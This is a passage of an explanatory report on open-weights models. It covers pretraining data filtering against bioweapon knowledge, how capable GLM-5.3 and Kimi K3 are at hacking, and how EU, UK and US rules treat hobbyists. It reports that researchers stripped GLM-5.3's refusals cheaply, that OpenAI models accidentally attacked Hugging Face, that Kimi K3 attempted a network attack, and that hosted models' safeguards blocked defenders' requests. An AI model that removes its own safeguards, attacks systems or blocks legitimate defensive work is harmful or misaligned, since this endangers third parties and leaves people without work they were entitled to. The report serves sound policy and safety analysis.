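A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an altered copy has little to reveal. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (the group behind GPT-Neo and GPT-J) and the UK AI Security Institute tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the training data of some. Their strongest filter used a list of suspicious terms and removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. In a gentler version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless.

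The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid safeguards added after training.

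Filtering has less effect when the user supplies the information. The filtered models could answer questions if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and a local model with a search tool might find such passages itself. A different safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the information may not gain much from the model.

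Filtering also seems to work poorly against general behaviour such as abusive language. The researchers suspect this is because the precise facts a model needs to explain a laboratory technique come from a small number of documents, while it can learn to be abusive from almost anywhere. A filter might therefore keep a locally run model from learning some dangerous biology, but it won't reliably stop an altered model from writing hateful messages. The same limit suggests that developers could filter out dangerous biology without making models worse at the fiction KoboldAI's users want.

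The effect of filtering depends on how it is done. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged documents altogether, but they tested fairly weak models, mainly with multiple-choice questions. Stronger models might work out the missing facts from what they know.

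Later research has mostly supported filtering as a way to make attacks harder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) considers it safer than relying on safeguards added after training, and says that restoring the missing knowledge would be quite expensive for an adversary. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering reduces unwanted abilities more in larger models, though the largest model in that test had only 1.8 billion parameters. But it also cites a case in which researchers improved some potentially dangerous abilities of Evo 2, a biological model, by training it on viral genomes that its developers had left out.

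In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated adjustments during the original training that made the model worse at predicting medical text, their harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone.

These methods make restoring the knowledge more expensive, but only one person has to do it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main cost to be collecting good training material, since the harmless biology dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. If someone with enough money and expertise retrained a filtered model and published the result, others could compress and copy it like any other altered model. Developers also cannot apply filtering to models that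 people have already downloaded.

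## What regulators can still control and how they treat hobbyists

Governments can't reliably control every copy of a model once it is in circulation, but they can still set conditions for releasing models, make rules for the websites that distribute them, and punish some uses. In 2026 they came under pressure to do more because open-weights models were getting much better at hacking. Most of the companies and officials in the dispute argued about models far too large to run on a home computer, but some of the rules they discussed would also affect KoboldAI's users.

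### The case for restricting some releases

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) acknowledges that open weights help with privacy and some safety research, but calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

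AISI also estimated how far open models trail hosted ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. AISI also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use the delay to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

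The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) found it potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who host such a model themselves can still bypass its safeguards.

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. The company had trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and at first gave access only to selected security partners. It withheld the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

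Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on September 29. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Vonk (2026), a supporter of local models, gives the detailed results in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6 percent and GLM-5.2 in none.

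Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated trials, depending on the technique, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. According to Vonk, removing the refusals cost them about $4,400, and they estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The model refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 percent afterwards, and it did no worse on science questions. Other people had put altered versions online within days of the release.

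Anthropic sells competing models, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI called it the most capable open-weights model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the best US models. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a somewhat longer gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has found for an open model.

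### The case against restrictions

On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organizations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

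The signatories argue that relying on a few hosted models would weaken competition and leave everyone exposed if one provider failed or suffered a breach. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organization, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The signatories admit that a developer can't control released weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

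A defender's request can look much like an attacker's, so a filter that blocks one may block both. Hugging Face recently had this problem when OpenAI's models accidentally attacked its systems. Hosted models failed to help with the defence, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience, in which an Anthropic model's safeguards flagged a team's request to check its own software for weaknesses.

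In a reply to the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly but a defence could take years. For hacking, Anthropic had tried to give defenders a head start by offering Mythos Preview to trusted organizations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that defenders can benefit without an open release. But Anthropic chooses who gets access, and an organization under attack may not have time to apply.

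A joint British and American test of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave opponents of restrictions some support. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested the model on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best hosted models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. However, Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

 

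*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, cited the Kimi K3 result as a sign that the alarm might be greater than the threat. That was a fair reading of Kimi K3, but a few weeks later GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits in Anthropic's tests. Those tests included 410 attempts, which would be ten for each of the 41 tasks in the same benchmark, though the two groups of testers used different procedures.

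Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Anthropic sells hosted models, and open ones undercut its prices. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Lawfare repeats a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that every few months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models.

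Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who took which side, however. Google and OpenAI also depend on selling hosted models, but unlike Anthropic, they signed the letter, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban, and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or hosted, with weaker ones exempt. The letter's signatories also favour rigorous evaluation. Neither text specifies what should happen to a model that fails.

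### What a release adds

One way to compare these arguments is to estimate marginal risk, the risk a newly released open model adds to what attackers can already do with older open models, hosted models and search engines. The estimate also has to account for attackers' skills and how well existing defences would cope.

The close match between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview shows how capable GLM-5.3 is. But the public couldn't use Mythos Preview, so what the release of GLM-5.3 added is better judged against models that people could already download. Of those, GLM-5.2 scored zero on one of Anthropic's tests, and Kimi K3 built no complete exploits in the joint test. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have given attackers something new.

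According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument is summarized in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model by October 6, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for a ban. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used.

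Amodei argues that banning US businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. A ban would also leave the weights available in other countries. The release of GLM-5.3 raises the baseline for the next model, a cumulative problem that OpenAI's researchers had warned about when they tested gpt-oss.

### Are these the models hobbyists run?

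Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on a base model with 700 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At 5 bits per parameter, about what a typical Q4 file uses, they would take up roughly 440 GB and 1,750 GB. The first would need 14 of Nvidia's top gaming cards and the second would need 55. Most KoboldCpp users run models less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.3.

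A rule that covered only the most capable models would therefore not affect most hobbyists for now. But criminals can rent a server as easily as anyone else, so the cost of hardware doesn't keep the large models away from them. Vonk, who generally favours running models at home, concludes that the barrier to this kind of hacking ability has fallen from an access programme for vetted defenders to "a rental bill".

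Small models are also improving. Anthropic's researchers tried GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, on a known flaw in Chrome. It produced a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and Vonk puts the cost at $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This suggests that a legal limit based on the number of parameters would soon be out of date. It doesn't show that a hobbyist's machine could produce the attack, because a model smaller than GLM-5.3 can still be too big for a home computer.

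The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends basing rules on a model's capability and on controls that regulators can enforce, rather than on whether its weights are open. Such rules would spare the fiction models that KoboldAI's users run today, but that would change if a model that fits on a gaming graphics card became good enough at hacking to cross the capability threshold.

### How European and British law treats hobbyists

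The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on developers. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide most of the technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

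Someone who modifies a model can become its legal provider too. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A standard estimate shows how far most hobbyists are from that limit:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

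Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so comparing token counts gives a rough comparison of computing power. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on about 402 billion tokens. The hobbyist who made KoboldAI's Janeway model fine-tuned GPT-J on some 2,210 ebooks, which would come to about 290 million tokens if each had 130,000. Each pass through the books would then take less than a thousandth of the computing power of the original training. To reach a third of it, the hobbyist would have needed about 134 billion tokens, or roughly a million ebooks.

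The guideline also doesn't cover the modifications that worry governments most. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took about 2,200 hours of processor time, a tiny amount compared with training a model of that size. A rule based on computing power doesn't distinguish between someone who removes a model's safeguards and someone who trains it on science fiction.

The AI Act also places no duties on people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional activities. Someone writing stories at home with KoboldCpp is clearly exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a volunteer who runs a model for strangers through the AI Horde, because the volunteer is unpaid but provides a service to others.

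The Act exempts free and open-source software, except from its rules on high-risk systems, prohibited practices and certain kinds of transparency, such as marking AI-generated content. Even those rules mainly cover systems supplied as part of a commercial activity, so they probably don't apply to a volunteer project like KoboldCpp.

Websites that host models have duties under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act. Hugging Face must let people report illegal content, and it can become liable if it knows about such content and doesn't remove it promptly. Uncensored text models usually aren't illegal in themselves, so the Act gives Hugging Face little reason to remove most of them. If lawmakers required hosts to remove uncensored models, hobbyists would lose their easiest source even if the law didn't mention hobbyists. Members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted that people would then turn to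 riskier websites.

British law goes further for one kind of model. Making or possessing realistic AI-generated sexual images of children is already a crime in the UK. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill added an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Hobbyists are not exempt, and the offence can apply to a model that never leaves someone's computer. But it depends on what the tool was made or adapted to do, so having a general program such as KoboldCpp isn't enough. The offence also covers only images, so it wouldn't apply to a model made to write role-plays like those UpGuard found.

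### American policy and released weights

In 2024, California came close to regulating the developers of the largest models with a bill called SB 1047. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million to train, and would have required developers to be able to shut them down. Critics objected that nobody can shut down weights that other people have downloaded, so the bill would effectively ban open releases.

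The final text doesn't support that objection, because it required a developer to shut down only the copies and altered versions under its own control. Developers of open models had more reason to worry about another clause, which would have required them to take reasonable care that altered versions of their models didn't create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. That is difficult when anyone can remove the safeguards.

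Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's thresholds would have exempted hobbyists, but a law written to meet Newsom's objection might cover them.

That July, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, had found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor new models and be ready to act if the evidence changed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

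By the summer of 2026, officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open models. Amodei wrote in July that the administration had also moved towards testing models before release. The dispute over GLM-5.3 was still going on in October.

A ban on companies using Chinese models might not mention people who run them at home. But Hugging Face is a US company, and if the ban also stopped it from hosting those models, KoboldCpp users would lose their usual source for Alibaba's Qwen family. That includes versions that are small enough for an ordinary graphics card and unrelated to the hacking tests that prompted the debate.
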